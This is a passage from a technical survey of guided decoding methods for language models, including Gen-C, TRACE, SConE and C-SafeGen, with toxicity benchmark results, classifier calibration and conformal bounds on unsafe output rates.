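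With a single draft, the guide did worse than masking. Dang and colleagues expected this, because resampling can't correct the guide when there is only one draft to choose from. The geometric mean also mixes Llama's predictions with those of a much weaker model, and the NFA's path counts may have added to the error. This proposal is probably a poor choice for a developer who can generate only one draft.

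With eight drafts, the guide raised the budget-aware mask's score by just 0.1 points and made generation much slower. On function calls, the time per token rose from 1.86 milliseconds with that mask to 5.26 with a guide of 1,024 hidden states, 8.23 with 4,096 and 17.30 with 16,384. These guides took 3.1, 4.9 and 10.2 times as long as unconstrained generation. Distillation took another two GPU-hours for sampling and between 0.2 and 3 for training.

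These figures make it doubtful that the guide is worth the extra computation here. If running time is proportional to the number of drafts, sixteen drafts with ordinary masking take slightly less time than two with the larger guide, and their JSON accuracy was 69.7%, compared with 69.2% for the guided drafts. For SQL, eight drafts with the budget-aware mask should take less time than four with the guide, and they were correct more often. The guide looks more useful when memory or a shared server limits the number of drafts.

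On CommonGen, Dang and colleagues also used the guide's look-ahead as the potential, with GPT-2-large as the language model. BLEU scores then improved with fewer drafts than when they used the guide only as the proposal.

Loula and colleagues measured the effects of weighting and resampling separately. They also used Spider and Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, with ten drafts and masking as the proposal. Masking alone gave 55.9% accuracy. Weighting the finished drafts raised it to 59.7%, and adding resampling during generation left it at 59.6%. They suggest that masking's distortion may be milder in code than in ordinary prose.

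Resampling helped more when the potential included checks that are too slow to run on every candidate token. For Python tasks, Loula and colleagues ran each unfinished program on a test case and dropped drafts that raised an error. SMC can use such checks because it runs them only once per draft, whereas a mask would have to run them for every token in the vocabulary.

### Rewriting a whole draft

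Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, correct drafts without a guide model. Their method, Gen-C, first samples a complete, unconstrained draft d from the language model. For each position in d, it then computes how likely every token would be if all the other tokens stayed the same. This requires scoring every text that differs from d in one token.

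The result is a separate probability distribution for each position. Gen-C treats the positions as independent, which gives a local distribution L_d over texts similar to d. Independence makes it possible to condition on the constraint exactly, as it does for a diffusion model's predictions within one step. Ahmed and colleagues represent the constraint as a circuit of "and" and "or" gates, which for some constraints is exponentially smaller than any DFA. In their example, a position has probabilities of 0.4 for "hate", 0.5 for "love" and 0.1 for "adore". Banning "hate" leaves a total of 0.6, and dividing by that total gives 0.83 for "love" and 0.17 for "adore".

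Gen-C draws a new text y from the conditioned distribution. Since L_d only approximates the language model near d, y needs a weight:

w = [p(y) × L_y(d)] / [p(d) × L_d(y | α)]

The weight's denominator is the probability of writing d and then turning it into y. The numerator is the language model's probability for y, times the probability that the local distribution around y would produce d. This last term accounts for the many drafts that can lead to the same y. Gen-C repeats the procedure several times and outputs one of the new texts, chosen with probability proportional to its weight. As with SMC, the output distribution approaches the target only as the number of drafts grows.

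Ahmed and colleagues prove that every output satisfies the constraint. To catch banned words spelled with unusual tokens, they convert each new text to its canonical tokens and set its weight to zero if those tokens break the ban. This check can still miss the same letters inside a longer word. The proof assumes that at least one text keeps a positive weight.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the method by barring Llama3-8B from writing any entry in a public list of profanities and slurs, to which they added versions with a leading space. They used 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings ranging from harmless to very toxic, and limited each continuation to 20 new tokens. Perspective API, an automatic scorer, rated five continuations of each prompt. The middle columns show how many prompts had at least one toxic continuation.

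| Decoder | Toxic prompts | Nontoxic prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 38.30% | 7.60% | 14.45 |
| Masking the listed words | 32.43% | 6.93% | 14.50 |
| Gen-C with the same list | 28.00% | 6.35% | 14.50 |

Both methods ban the same words, but on toxic prompts Gen-C lowered the rate by 10.3 points and masking by 5.9. A masked decoder can write most of an insult before the ban takes effect, and then has to finish the sentence with another word. Gen-C can also change the earlier words, and its weights favour texts to which the language model assigns high probability as a whole. The result is direct evidence that a banned-word list works better when the method accounts for the whole text. Still, more than a quarter of the toxic prompts led to a toxic continuation that contained none of the listed words.

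The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from rewriting and how much from choosing among several drafts, because Gen-C used five drafts per output and Ahmed and colleagues didn't test masking with five weighted drafts. In a separate task, finding the path across a game map with the lowest total weight, they compared Gen-C with resampling the model's own unconstrained drafts. A small network found such a path in 62.0% of cases alone, 69.1% with resampling and 78.1% with Gen-C.

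Gen-C requires a lot of computation for long texts. With 20 tokens and a vocabulary of about 128,000, computing the local distribution around one draft means scoring more than 2.5 million texts. In the toxicity test, Ahmed and colleagues therefore considered only the most probable tokens at each position. This shortcut can exclude some acceptable texts, and adding more drafts wouldn't restore them.

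## Reweighting by a classifier of the whole text

When Gen-C barred Llama3-8B from using a long list of slurs, more than a quarter of the toxic prompts still led to a toxic continuation. TRACE, the system by Yidou-Weng and colleagues, therefore replaces the automaton with a classifier of the finished text. The HMM guide supplies the classifier's average score over possible continuations, called the expected attribute probability.

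### One weight per token

For most classifiers, computing this average is impractical even with an HMM. If the classifier is a neural network, a program would have to run it on every possible continuation. TRACE instead uses a factorised classifier, which gives every token v in the vocabulary a weight w(v) between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights of all tokens in the text:

p(s | x₁…xₙ) = w(x₁) × w(x₂) × … × w(xₙ)

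Here s means that the text has the attribute. For non-toxicity, a harmless token should have a weight close to 1 and a slur a weight close to 0, so a single slur gives even a long text a low score. This form suits attributes defined by the absence of something, which is why TRACE models non-toxicity rather than toxicity.

The product splits at any position into one factor for the tokens already written and another for the tokens still to come. Only the second factor is uncertain, and its average under an HMM can be computed exactly.

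### Averaging over every continuation

Let Rₜ(z) be the average product of the weights after position t, if the guide is in hidden state z at that position. After the last token nothing is left to multiply, so Rₙ(z) = 1 for every z. The values for each earlier position follow from those for the next one:

Rₜ(zₜ) = Σ p(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ) × Rₜ₊₁(zₜ₊₁) × Σ p(v | zₜ₊₁) × w(v)

This is Ctrl-G's recursion without the automaton. The inner sum is now the average weight of the tokens that zₜ₊₁ emits. A weight of 0 would ban a single token, but a product of weights can't ban the phrase "peanut butter" because each word is acceptable without the other.

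While writing, the decoder uses the forward algorithm to find the probability of each hidden state after a candidate token v. The expected attribute probability of v is then

E(v) = w(x₁) × … × w(xₜ₋₁) × w(v) × Σ p(z | text so far, v) × Rₜ(z), summing over hidden states z

and the decoder draws the next token from

p_TRACE(v | text so far) ∝ p(v | text so far) × E(v)

The weights of the tokens already written are the same for every candidate, so they cancel when the decoder rescales.

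In the "It's a pain" example, "in" has a low expected score because the guide gives "the ass" a probability of 0.3 after it and "the butt" 0.15, but "the neck" only 0.05. Multiplying each word's probability by its expected score gives weights of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 for "in" and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for "to". If these were the only two candidates, the probability of "in" would fall from 75% to 27%.

With 4,096 hidden states and 20 tokens, the table of R values has only about 82,000 entries. Like Ctrl-G's table, it works for every prompt.

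### The three-token example with weights

The guide from the three-token example shows what the look-ahead adds. Its hidden state A mostly emits x, and B mostly emits y. Suppose y is now a rude token with a weight of 0.2, while x and e have weights of 1. The average weight of a token is then 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.92 from A and 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.52 from B.

| Tokens written | R for state A | R for state B |
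|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.880 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.412 |

The 0.880 is 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.52, where 0.9 is the probability of staying in A and 0.1 is the probability of moving to B. The last column of the next table shows the result if the decoder multiplies by each token's own weight and ignores later tokens.

| First token | Language model | Expected score | Product | Rescaled | Own weight only |
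|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.5 | 0.710 | 0.355 | 0.646 | 0.595 |
| y | 0.2 | 0.092 | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.048 |
| e | 0.3 | 0.586 | 0.176 | 0.320 | 0.357 |

Both x and e are harmless, but the look-ahead favours x because a guide that has just emitted x is probably in state A, where y is rare. After e, the two states are equally likely. The rude token becomes much less likely, but the decoder still writes it 3.4% of the time.

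### Fitting the weights

TRACE learns its weights from an external scorer, which may be a trained classifier or an online service. For non-toxicity, Yidou-Weng and colleagues had GPT-2-large continue training prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the results with Perspective API. Taking logarithms turns the product of weights into a sum, so the fit is a linear regression. For each text, training minimises

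(log p_scorer(s | text) − Σ log w(xᵢ))², summing over the text's tokens

The logarithms make mistakes on toxic texts count for more. Suppose the classifier predicts 0.5. If the scorer's value is 0.9, the squared error is 0.35, but if it is 0.1, the error is 2.59, more than seven times as large. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, would penalise both predictions equally. Toxic texts are rare in the training data, so a symmetric loss could stay low even if many of them were missed. Yidou-Weng and colleagues also push the scores toward 0 and 1, both before the fit and during decoding.

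The fit takes at most about ten seconds. By comparison, GeDi needs about five hours of training for a new attribute.

### Results on RealToxicityPrompts

Yidou-Weng and colleagues tested TRACE on 10,000 prompts with GPT-2-large and on 1,000 with Google's Gemma-2B. They followed the set-up of *DExperts* (2021), which steers a language model with one helper model trained on wanted text and another on unwanted text. In each test, the language model continues each prompt 25 times, by up to 20 tokens, and Perspective API rates every continuation.

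The table also includes DPO (direct preference optimisation), which retrains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. "Distinct pairs" measures diversity as the number of different two-word sequences in the 25 continuations, relative to their length.

| Model and method | Average highest toxicity | Chance of any toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity | Distinct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
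| GPT-2-large, no guidance | 0.385 | 0.254 | 25.6 | 0.87 |
| GPT-2-large, GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.0 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2-large, DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2-large, FUDGE | 0.302 | 0.371 | 13.0 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2-large, DPO | 0.180 | 0.026 | 21.6 | 0.76 |
| GPT-2-large, TRACE | 0.163 | 0.016 | 29.8 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2B, no guidance | 0.359 | 0.23 | 15.8 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-2B, DPO | 0.222 | 0.06 | 14.4 | 0.74 |
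| Gemma-2B, TRACE | 0.189 | 0.02 | 17.7 | 0.86 |

TRACE had the lowest toxicity on both models, with a modest rise in perplexity and almost no loss of diversity. DPO and FUDGE had lower perplexity than the unguided model, but their text was also less varied, so Yidou-Weng and colleagues interpret the lower perplexity as a sign of repetition rather than an advantage.

The comparison with DPO is the most reliable because the researchers ran DPO themselves. They took the figures for GeDi, DExperts and FUDGE from papers published in 2021 and 2022, and Perspective API's scores have changed over time. *RealToxicityPrompts* originally contained 21,744 prompts that counted as toxic. When *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored the same prompts in February 2023, only 11,676 did. A method can therefore look better just because it was tested later.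 The published comparison may show this effect, since two older detoxification methods, DAPT and PPLM, score 0.428 and 0.520 for average highest toxicity, which is worse than GPT-2-large with no guidance.

Perspective API also supplied the scores used to train TRACE's classifier, so the test partly measures how well TRACE meets the standard it was trained on. Yidou-Weng and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini rate Gemma-2B's continuations from 1 to 5. Gemma-2B's non-toxicity rating rose from 4.39 to 4.69 with TRACE and to 4.65 with DPO. These ratings support the direction of the result, but TRACE's lead over DPO is small.

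In 2026, Liu and colleagues retested TRACE with its released HMM. At guidance strength 1, they measured an average highest toxicity of 0.187, the same as Yidou-Weng and colleagues had reported without sharpening during decoding, but a higher perplexity of 36.7, compared with 27.5. Later retests will need another scorer, because Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day.

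### Running time and newer models

TRACE takes about 1.2 times as long per token as the language model alone. GeDi and DExperts take two to three times as long, and PPLM, which repeatedly adjusts the language model's internal values during generation, takes about 40 times as long. These factors also come from earlier papers, so differences in hardware and software may affect them. *DExperts* reports 0.094 seconds for a 20-token continuation without steering and 0.186 to 0.334 seconds with it.

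Both of the language models used with TRACE are small, and few tests use newer ones. The LTLA experiments use the same kind of classifier with a better guide. They include the two-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL-2B, on which toxicity fell much less than on GPT-2-large. The 2026 retest used GPT-2-large again.

These results may not carry over to a current chat assistant. Such a model seldom continues a neutral opening with an insult, so there would be less toxicity to remove. Its answers also depend on a long conversation, which an HMM trained on short samples without prompts would represent poorly. More distillation data helps a little. In an earlier version of the TRACE paper, toxicity fell to 0.195 with an HMM trained on a million samples from Gemma-2B and to 0.189 with one trained on ten million.

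### Other attributes and combinations

A new attribute needs only a new list of weights, so Yidou-Weng and colleagues could train classifiers for 76 fictional and historical characters, using about 300 question-and-answer pairs for each. Training took around three seconds per character. With GPT-2-large, most characters scored higher under TRACE than when a prompt alone told the model which role to play.

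That result is weak evidence of good role-playing, because the score came from the same classifiers that steered the text. The sample answers suggest that TRACE mainly changes the vocabulary. When the researchers asked Gemma-2B, in the role of Thor, how it defined freedom, the answer mentioned Loki, Odin and a "mighty Norse god" but wasn't written as if Thor were speaking.

The method can also handle two attributes at once. If the attributes are independent given the text, multiplying the classifiers' scores gives the probability that the text has both. The product of two factorised classifiers is also factorised, with weights w₁(v) × w₂(v), so the recursion gives the exact average of the product. Multiplying two separately computed averages is only an approximation, because continuations that score well on one attribute may tend to score badly on the other.

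Yidou-Weng and colleagues tried to make GPT-2-large's continuations of 7,500 prompts both political and non-toxic:

| Guidance | Average highest toxicity | Average political score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.386 | 0.169 | 25.7 |
| Non-toxic | 0.186 | 0.168 | 27.3 |
| Political | 0.379 | 0.333 | 29.3 |
| Both | 0.190 | 0.344 | 29.7 |

Combining the two attributes barely lowered either score. But they didn't conflict much in this dataset, so the test doesn't show how well TRACE handles conflicting attributes.

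### What a product of weights misses

A factorised classifier gives "stupid" the same weight in "you are stupid", in "you are not stupid" and in a complaint that quotes the insult. Adding "not" multiplies the score by w("not"), which is at most 1, so "you are not stupid" can never score better than "you are stupid".

Word order doesn't affect the score either, so "Kill time, not people" scores the same as "Kill people, not time". Sarcasm can go undetected because it can be hurtful without containing any suspicious words. Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, give the example "he's got some attitude!", whose snarky tone doesn't come from any particular token.

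Yidou-Weng and colleagues measured how much the simple, factorised classifier loses by comparing it with a neural one. On toxicity, the factorised classifier had a cross-entropy of 0.386 against the external scorer, and the neural one had 0.007. On political content, where individual words probably reveal more, the values were 0.0064 and 0.0003.

TRACE still had lower toxicity than GeDi and FUDGE, which use neural networks. Yidou-Weng and colleagues conclude that an exact average can make up for a crude classifier. That is plausible, but the borrowed baseline scores weaken the comparison. The prompts may also favour TRACE if most of GPT-2's toxic continuations contain an obvious insult, which a list of weights can easily detect.

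The product form also penalises length. Each additional token multiplies the score by at most 1, so a text can never score higher than its beginning. In the HMM from TRACE, the average expected score over 32 tokens was 0.069, or about 0.92 per token. At that rate, an ordinary 100-token text would score about 0.0002. The length penalty adds to the decoder's tendency to stop early under strong guidance.

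### Keeping the neural classifier

SConE, the system by Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, makes the opposite compromise. It keeps a neural classifier that can read context and approximates the average over continuations. For each of the language model's most probable next tokens, it

1. samples one complete continuation with a separate, faster model,
2. computes how likely every token would be at each position if the rest of the sample stayed the same, as Gen-C does,
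3. runs the classifier on the sample and finds how its score would respond to small changes in the text,
4. uses these two results to estimate the average score of similar continuations.

Step 4 treats the classifier as a straight line near the sample. Let φ be the classifier, d the sample, e(d) the average of the number lists (embeddings) that represent its tokens, and ē the same average over all similar texts, weighted by their probability. The estimate is

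φ(d) + ∇φ(d) · (ē − e(d))

where ∇φ(d), the gradient, records how strongly the score responds to each number in the embedding. The approximation is good if similar texts have similar scores, but a single "not" can change a text's meaning and send the score far from that line.

Ahmed, Belem and colleagues tested SConE with Llama-3.2-1B on 400 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, half of them toxic, with ten continuations of up to 25 tokens each. Without guidance, 37.25% of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. Generating several texts and keeping the best-scoring one reduced this to 2.75%, and SConE reduced it to 0.25%, or one prompt in 400. Perplexity rose from 12.2 to 14.9.

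The same classifier steered and scored the text, so an independent scorer might find more toxicity. SConE's results aren't comparable with TRACE's because the language models, prompts and scorers differ. When the researchers reversed the classifier's score, 93.75% of prompts produced toxic text with SConE, so anyone who controls the decoder can use the method to increase toxicity as well as reduce it.

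### The probability that remains

A ban gives forbidden tokens a weight of exactly zero. TRACE's fitted weights are always positive, since no finite sum of logarithms corresponds to zero, so the decoder can only make a token less likely. How much less depends on the alternatives. If the language model gives an unwanted token a probability of p, and its expected score is r times that of every other candidate, its new probability is

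pr / (1 − p + pr)

With r = 0.01, reweighting leaves the unwanted token with a probability of about 1% if p = 0.5, but almost 50% if p = 0.99. Soft reweighting is therefore weakest where the language model strongly prefers the unwanted token.

Small remaining probabilities also add up over a long text. If the chance of an unwanted token is 0.0001 at every step, the chance that at least one appears in 500 steps is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Keeping the total chance to 0.1% would require a chance of about 0.000002 per step. A token with a language-model probability of 0.5 would then need an expected score 500,000 times lower than that of the alternatives.

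TRACE's measured results are of a similar size. With GPT-2-large, 1.6% of prompts still had at least one toxic continuation among 25 of up to 20 tokens each, or at most 500 tokens per prompt. Yidou-Weng and colleagues used top-p sampling with p = 0.9, which already removes many improbable tokens, so ordinary sampling might produce toxic continuations for more prompts.

In the 1,000-token LTLA test, the chance of any toxic continuation fell from 0.226 to 0.006, lower than in the short texts. This seems to contradict the reasoning above, but one nasty sentence may have little effect on Perspective API's score for a long text that is otherwise harmless. A person who receives that sentence might judge it differently.

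A developer who needs certain strings never to appear can add an automaton to TRACE. The table then has an entry for each pair of a hidden state z and an automaton state q:

Rₜ(zₜ, qₜ) = Σ p(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ) × Σ p(v | zₜ₊₁) × w(v) × Rₜ₊₁(zₜ₊₁, δ(qₜ, v))

The last entries are 1 or 0, as in Ctrl-G, and give the same hard guarantee under the same conditions. The weights make other unwanted text less likely. TRACE's published tests don't include this combination.

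## What classifier calibration can and cannot secure

TRACE makes unwanted text rarer, but a developer can't tell from its weights how much remains. A school, for instance, might want to know that at least 99% of its homework helper's answers are acceptable. A classifier's scores can supply such a figure only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often texts are acceptable. Of all the texts a calibrated classifier scores 0.9, nine in ten are acceptable.

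### Measuring calibration

If q is the classifier's score for a text, calibration means that

P(acceptable | q) = q, for every value of q

No test set has enough texts at every possible score, so researchers group the scores into bins. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), compares the classifier's average confidence in each bin with the share of its verdicts that are correct:

ECE = Σ (texts in the bin / all texts) × |share correct − average confidence|, summing over bins

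Suppose a classifier judges 60 texts with confidence 0.95 and gets 48 right, then judges 40 with confidence 0.7 and gets 28 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15 in the upper bin and zero in the lower one. The upper bin holds 60% of the texts, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. On answers, the guards' average ECE ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%, and they tended to be overconfident. A guard could also label text accurately while giving poorly calibrated probabilities. On prompts designed to break a model's safety training, WildGuard's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms,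 was 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%.

Some newer guards are better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average ECE of 8.75% for its guard. The paper also counts wrong verdicts given with more than 90% confidence, because the average can be low even when these occur. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an ECE of 4.3% for a guard that outputs only a label, and 1.5% after temperature scaling, which divides the score's log-odds, ln(q / (1 − q)), by a single number fitted to labelled examples.

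A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't make a classifier useful. If 87.5% of a model's texts are acceptable, a classifier that gives every text a score of 0.875 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish acceptable texts from unacceptable ones.

### The safe rate after reweighting

Ideal soft reweighting multiplies the language model's probability for each finished text by q and rescales:

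p′(text) = p(text) × q(text) / E[q]

E[q] is the average score over the language model's own texts. The safe rate, the share of output that is acceptable, is the sum of p′ over all acceptable texts. Among texts with the same score q, a share q is acceptable, so

safe rate = E[q × P(acceptable | q)] / E[q] = E[q²] / E[q]

Without reweighting, the safe rate is E[q]. Reweighting raises it by Var(q) / E[q], since E[q²] equals E[q]² plus the variance of q. The constant classifier leaves the safe rate unchanged because its scores have no variance. A calibrated classifier that outputs only 0 or 1 raises the safe rate to 100%.

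Suppose nine texts in ten score 0.95 and one scores 0.2.

| Weight given to each text | Low-scoring texts' share of the output | Safe rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 87.5% |
| q | 2.3% | 93.3% |
| q² | 0.5% | 94.6% |
| Zero for low-scoring texts | 0% | 95% |

Weighting texts by q alone can't raise the safe rate above 95%, because the safe rate is then a weighted average of the scores and can't exceed the highest score, 0.95. One in twenty of the texts with that score is unacceptable, and the developer can't tell which from the score. To get past 95%, the developer needs a classifier that separates texts better, since stronger guidance won't help.

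### Guides and prompts that break the formula

The formula assumes that texts with the same score get the same weight. A real decoder relies on a guide model's estimates, whose errors multiply from token to token, so two texts that both score 0.95 can get very different weights.

Suppose one in ten of the texts that score 0.95 is sarcastic, half of the sarcastic texts are unacceptable, and all the rest are acceptable. Then 95% of the group is acceptable, so the classifier is calibrated. If the guide's errors triple the weight of the sarcastic texts, the safe rate drops to 86.2%, which is lower than with no guidance.

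Calibration is also an average over the prompts in the calibration data. Suppose these data contain five ordinary prompts for every hostile one, and each prompt leads to the same number of answers that score 0.95. If 99% of those answers are acceptable after ordinary prompts and 75% after hostile ones, the average is 95%. In a service that receives only hostile prompts, at most 75% of answers would be acceptable, assuming that none score above 0.95 and that lower-scoring answers are acceptable less often.

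A classifier's calibration can vary with the text it scores. Liu, Huang and colleagues found that the guard HarmBench-Llama had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 15.1% on one set of answers and 52.5% on another. ECE also varied with the language model that wrote the answers, from 6.4% to 26.7% across ten models. Guidance changes what a model writes, so calibration measured on unguided text may not hold during guided decoding.

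The effect of a confidence threshold can shift in the same way. *UniGuard* (2026) has a guard decide cases by itself when its confidence is above a threshold and pass the rest on for review. It sets the threshold so that the guard decides 80% of the development cases. Without calibration training, the guard decided only 34% to 42% of the cases in three new benchmarks.

### TRACE's reshaped scores

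To push the external scorer's values toward 0 and 1 before fitting TRACE's token weights, Yidou-Weng and colleagues transform each non-toxicity score p:

p′ = σ(b × ln(p / (1 − p)) + c)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns log-odds back into a number between 0 and 1. With their settings, b = 10 and c = 3, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.95, 0.4 becomes 0.26, and 0.2 becomes 0.00002. A similar transformation can also sharpen the expected scores during decoding. They tested the two steps separately on GPT-2-large:

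| Variant | Average highest toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.385 | 25.4% | 25.6 |
| TRACE, original scores | 0.353 | 19.6% | 25.4 |
| TRACE, scores reshaped for training | 0.187 | 2.6% | 27.5 |
| TRACE, reshaped for training and decoding | 0.163 | 1.6% | 29.8 |

The original scores account for only 14% of the total drop in average highest toxicity. Reshaping them for training adds 75%, and reshaping them during decoding adds the remaining 11%. The original scores probably contribute so little because they are too close together. A text that scores 0.95 gets less than five times the weight of one that scores 0.2, while their transformed scores differ by a factor of about 50,000. The fitted token weights can only approximate that gap, but they still separate toxic from harmless text much more strongly.

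The transformed scores are no longer probabilities. Temperature scaling uses the same formula with c = 0 and chooses b to match observed frequencies. For an overconfident classifier, this b is below 1. To improve control, TRACE instead sets b to 10, which pushes scores toward the extremes, and c to 3, which multiplies the odds of "non-toxic" by 20.

The average expected non-toxicity of 0.069 in TRACE's HMM therefore doesn't mean that 93% of GPT-2's short texts are toxic. Liu and colleagues use "better calibrated" to mean that their retrained HMMs make milder corrections that fit the language model better.

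A developer can still calculate the safe rate after reshaping the scores if the original scores q are calibrated. If the decoder weights each text by a transformed score f(q), the safe rate is E[f(q) × q] / E[f(q)]. In the example with scores of 0.95 and 0.2, TRACE's transformation gives 95.0%, the highest rate that any weighting by score can achieve. But TRACE's original scores don't appear to be calibrated either.

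### The same scorer for training and testing

TRACE relies on Perspective API for its training labels and test results. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. They point out that its scores don't correspond to any real-world frequency, because its developer normalised them on a dataset that was half toxic.

Suppose a toxicity score of 0.9 is exactly right for the balanced dataset, where it means odds of nine to one. If 2% of a model's texts are toxic, Bayes' rule gives odds of 9 × 0.02/0.98, or 0.18, so only 16% of the texts with that score are toxic. TRACE's 0.163 is an average of Perspective API's highest ratings, not a percentage of unacceptable texts or prompts.

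Using the same scorer for training and testing also hides its mistakes. An early version of Perspective API rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. If the training labels contain errors like this, TRACE's classifier gives low weights to words for identities, the decoder avoids them, and the test counts the result as an improvement. Hartmann and colleagues also report that Perspective API often misses hate speech that depends on background knowledge. The text it misses gets a good score in both training and testing.

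Hartmann and colleagues also report that Perspective API read only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit its published documentation didn't mention. That is roughly 100 tokens of English. If the LTLA researchers submitted each of their 1,000-token continuations in a single request, the scores covered only about the first tenth of each. This might explain why their long texts appeared less toxic than short ones.

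A developer can avoid the circularity by having people label a sample of the final system's output. These labels can also support a statistical bound.

### A threshold with a statistical bound

A developer can release a text only if its score is at least some threshold λ, and refuse or rewrite it otherwise. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, describes how to choose λ so that, with high probability, at most a share α of the released texts is unacceptable. The developer collects labelled outputs and then

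1. starts with the strictest threshold and finds the share of unacceptable texts among the n that pass,
2. adds a margin of √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) for sampling error, where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails,
3. lowers the threshold step by step as long as the total is at most α, and stops at the first failure.

The last threshold that passed is λ. Testing in this fixed order lets the developer try many thresholds without enlarging the margin.

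With δ = 0.1 and 1,000 passing texts, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. If 20 of these texts are unacceptable, the bound is 5.9%. With 10,000 texts and the same 2% failure rate, the bound is 3.2%.

This guarantee doesn't require the score to be calibrated. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) explains that if a score of 0.9 really means 0.7, the procedure picks a stricter threshold, perhaps 0.95. In its experiments, recalibration reduced expected calibration error from 0.18 to 0.06 but changed the share of accepted cases by at most 2.5 percentage points, and how well the score ranked the cases mattered more.

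Setting a threshold does require enough variety in the scores. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, 99.8% of the scores from a guard that reasons before answering were almost exactly zero or one. When allowed to flag only 1% of harmless cases, the guard kept about a tenth of its ability to detect harmful ones.

A strict target can also require many refusals. If a share μ of all texts is unacceptable, any method that achieves the target α must refuse at least (μ − α) / (1 − α) of all texts. In the example with scores of 0.95 and 0.2, μ is 12.5%, so a 1% target requires refusing at least 11.6% of texts. Reaching that minimum requires a classifier that refuses only unacceptable texts. With only these two scores, the developer would have to refuse everything, since even among texts scored 0.95, 5% are unacceptable.

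A similar method limits how often a filter blocks acceptable text. Suppose a developer scores 999 acceptable texts and blocks any new text whose score would rank among the ten lowest of the 1,000. If a new acceptable text comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to have any rank, so the filter blocks it with probability 1%. *ConformalGuard* (2026) applies this argument to phishing filters and shows that if the source changes, a limit of α rises to α + ε, where ε is the total variation distance between the distributions of old and new acceptable texts. A distance of 0.05 would raise the limit from 1% to 6%.

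All of these bounds assume that the calibration texts are correctly labeled and are a random sample of what the system will produce in use, with the same mix of prompts, language model, guide and settings. When Kotte used calibration data from a different dataset, on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold after every answer didn't reduce that number. The mix of prompts also changes when people deliberately search for ones that defeat a filter.

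### C-SafeGen

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) applies such a bound to text that a guard model checks during generation. The language model writes one claim at a time, usually about a sentence long. The program treats a claim as complete when it has reached a minimum length and a full stop or line break becomes likely enough. The guard then scores the prompt and all the text so far. Unless its score for "safe" exceeds its highest score for an unsafe category by a set margin, the program deletes the latest claim and has the language model write it again. If this happens too often, the program adds random noise to the language model's stored internal values to get a different continuation.

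Kang and colleagues define the risk of an answer as one minus the guard's probability for "safe". To certify a configuration, they average this risk over N calibration prompts to get R̂ and compute two upper bounds r by solving

R̂ ln(R̂/r) + (1 − R̂) ln((1 − R̂)/(1 − r)) = ln(1/δ) / N

e × P(Binomial(N, r) ≤ N × R̂, rounded up) = δ

The certificate is the smaller value of r. With a measured risk of R̂ = 0.02, N = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the certificate is about 3%, much tighter than the 5.9% from the simpler margin. If the measured risk is zero, with the same N and δ, the certificate is 0.23%. To certify several configurations at once, the method divides δ among them.

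As stated, the theorem bounds the risk of an answer by r with probability at least 1 − δ, but the inequalities in its proof bound the average risk over answers. An average risk of 0.10 could mean that every answer has a risk of 0.10, or that one answer in ten has a risk of 1.

Kang and colleagues tested the method on two Llama models, using harmful requests with added text optimised to defeat the models' safety training. They set a target risk of 0.10, and the average risk stayed below it in every tested configuration. A larger margin made the risk lower and steadier. Each answer took about seven seconds, or less than five when the guard reused its earlier computations. Generating ten answers and picking the safest took more than 40 seconds and resulted in a higher risk. The paper doesn't report δ or the number of calibration prompts, so readers can't recompute the certificates.

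A second theorem states that, without the added noise, the output follows the language model's distribution conditioned on the guard's approval. This is true only if all approved texts have the same product of approval rates over their claims. Suppose a model is equally likely to open with claim A or claim B, and the guard approves both. After A, it approves one in ten of the possible next claims, and after B, all of them. Under exact conditioning, 9% of answers would open with A. C-SafeGen rewrites only the latest claim, so 50% of its answers open with A, the same distortion that masking causes with tokens. The proof is wrong because it includes the approval rate one extra time, which cancels the rescaling caused by repeated attempts.

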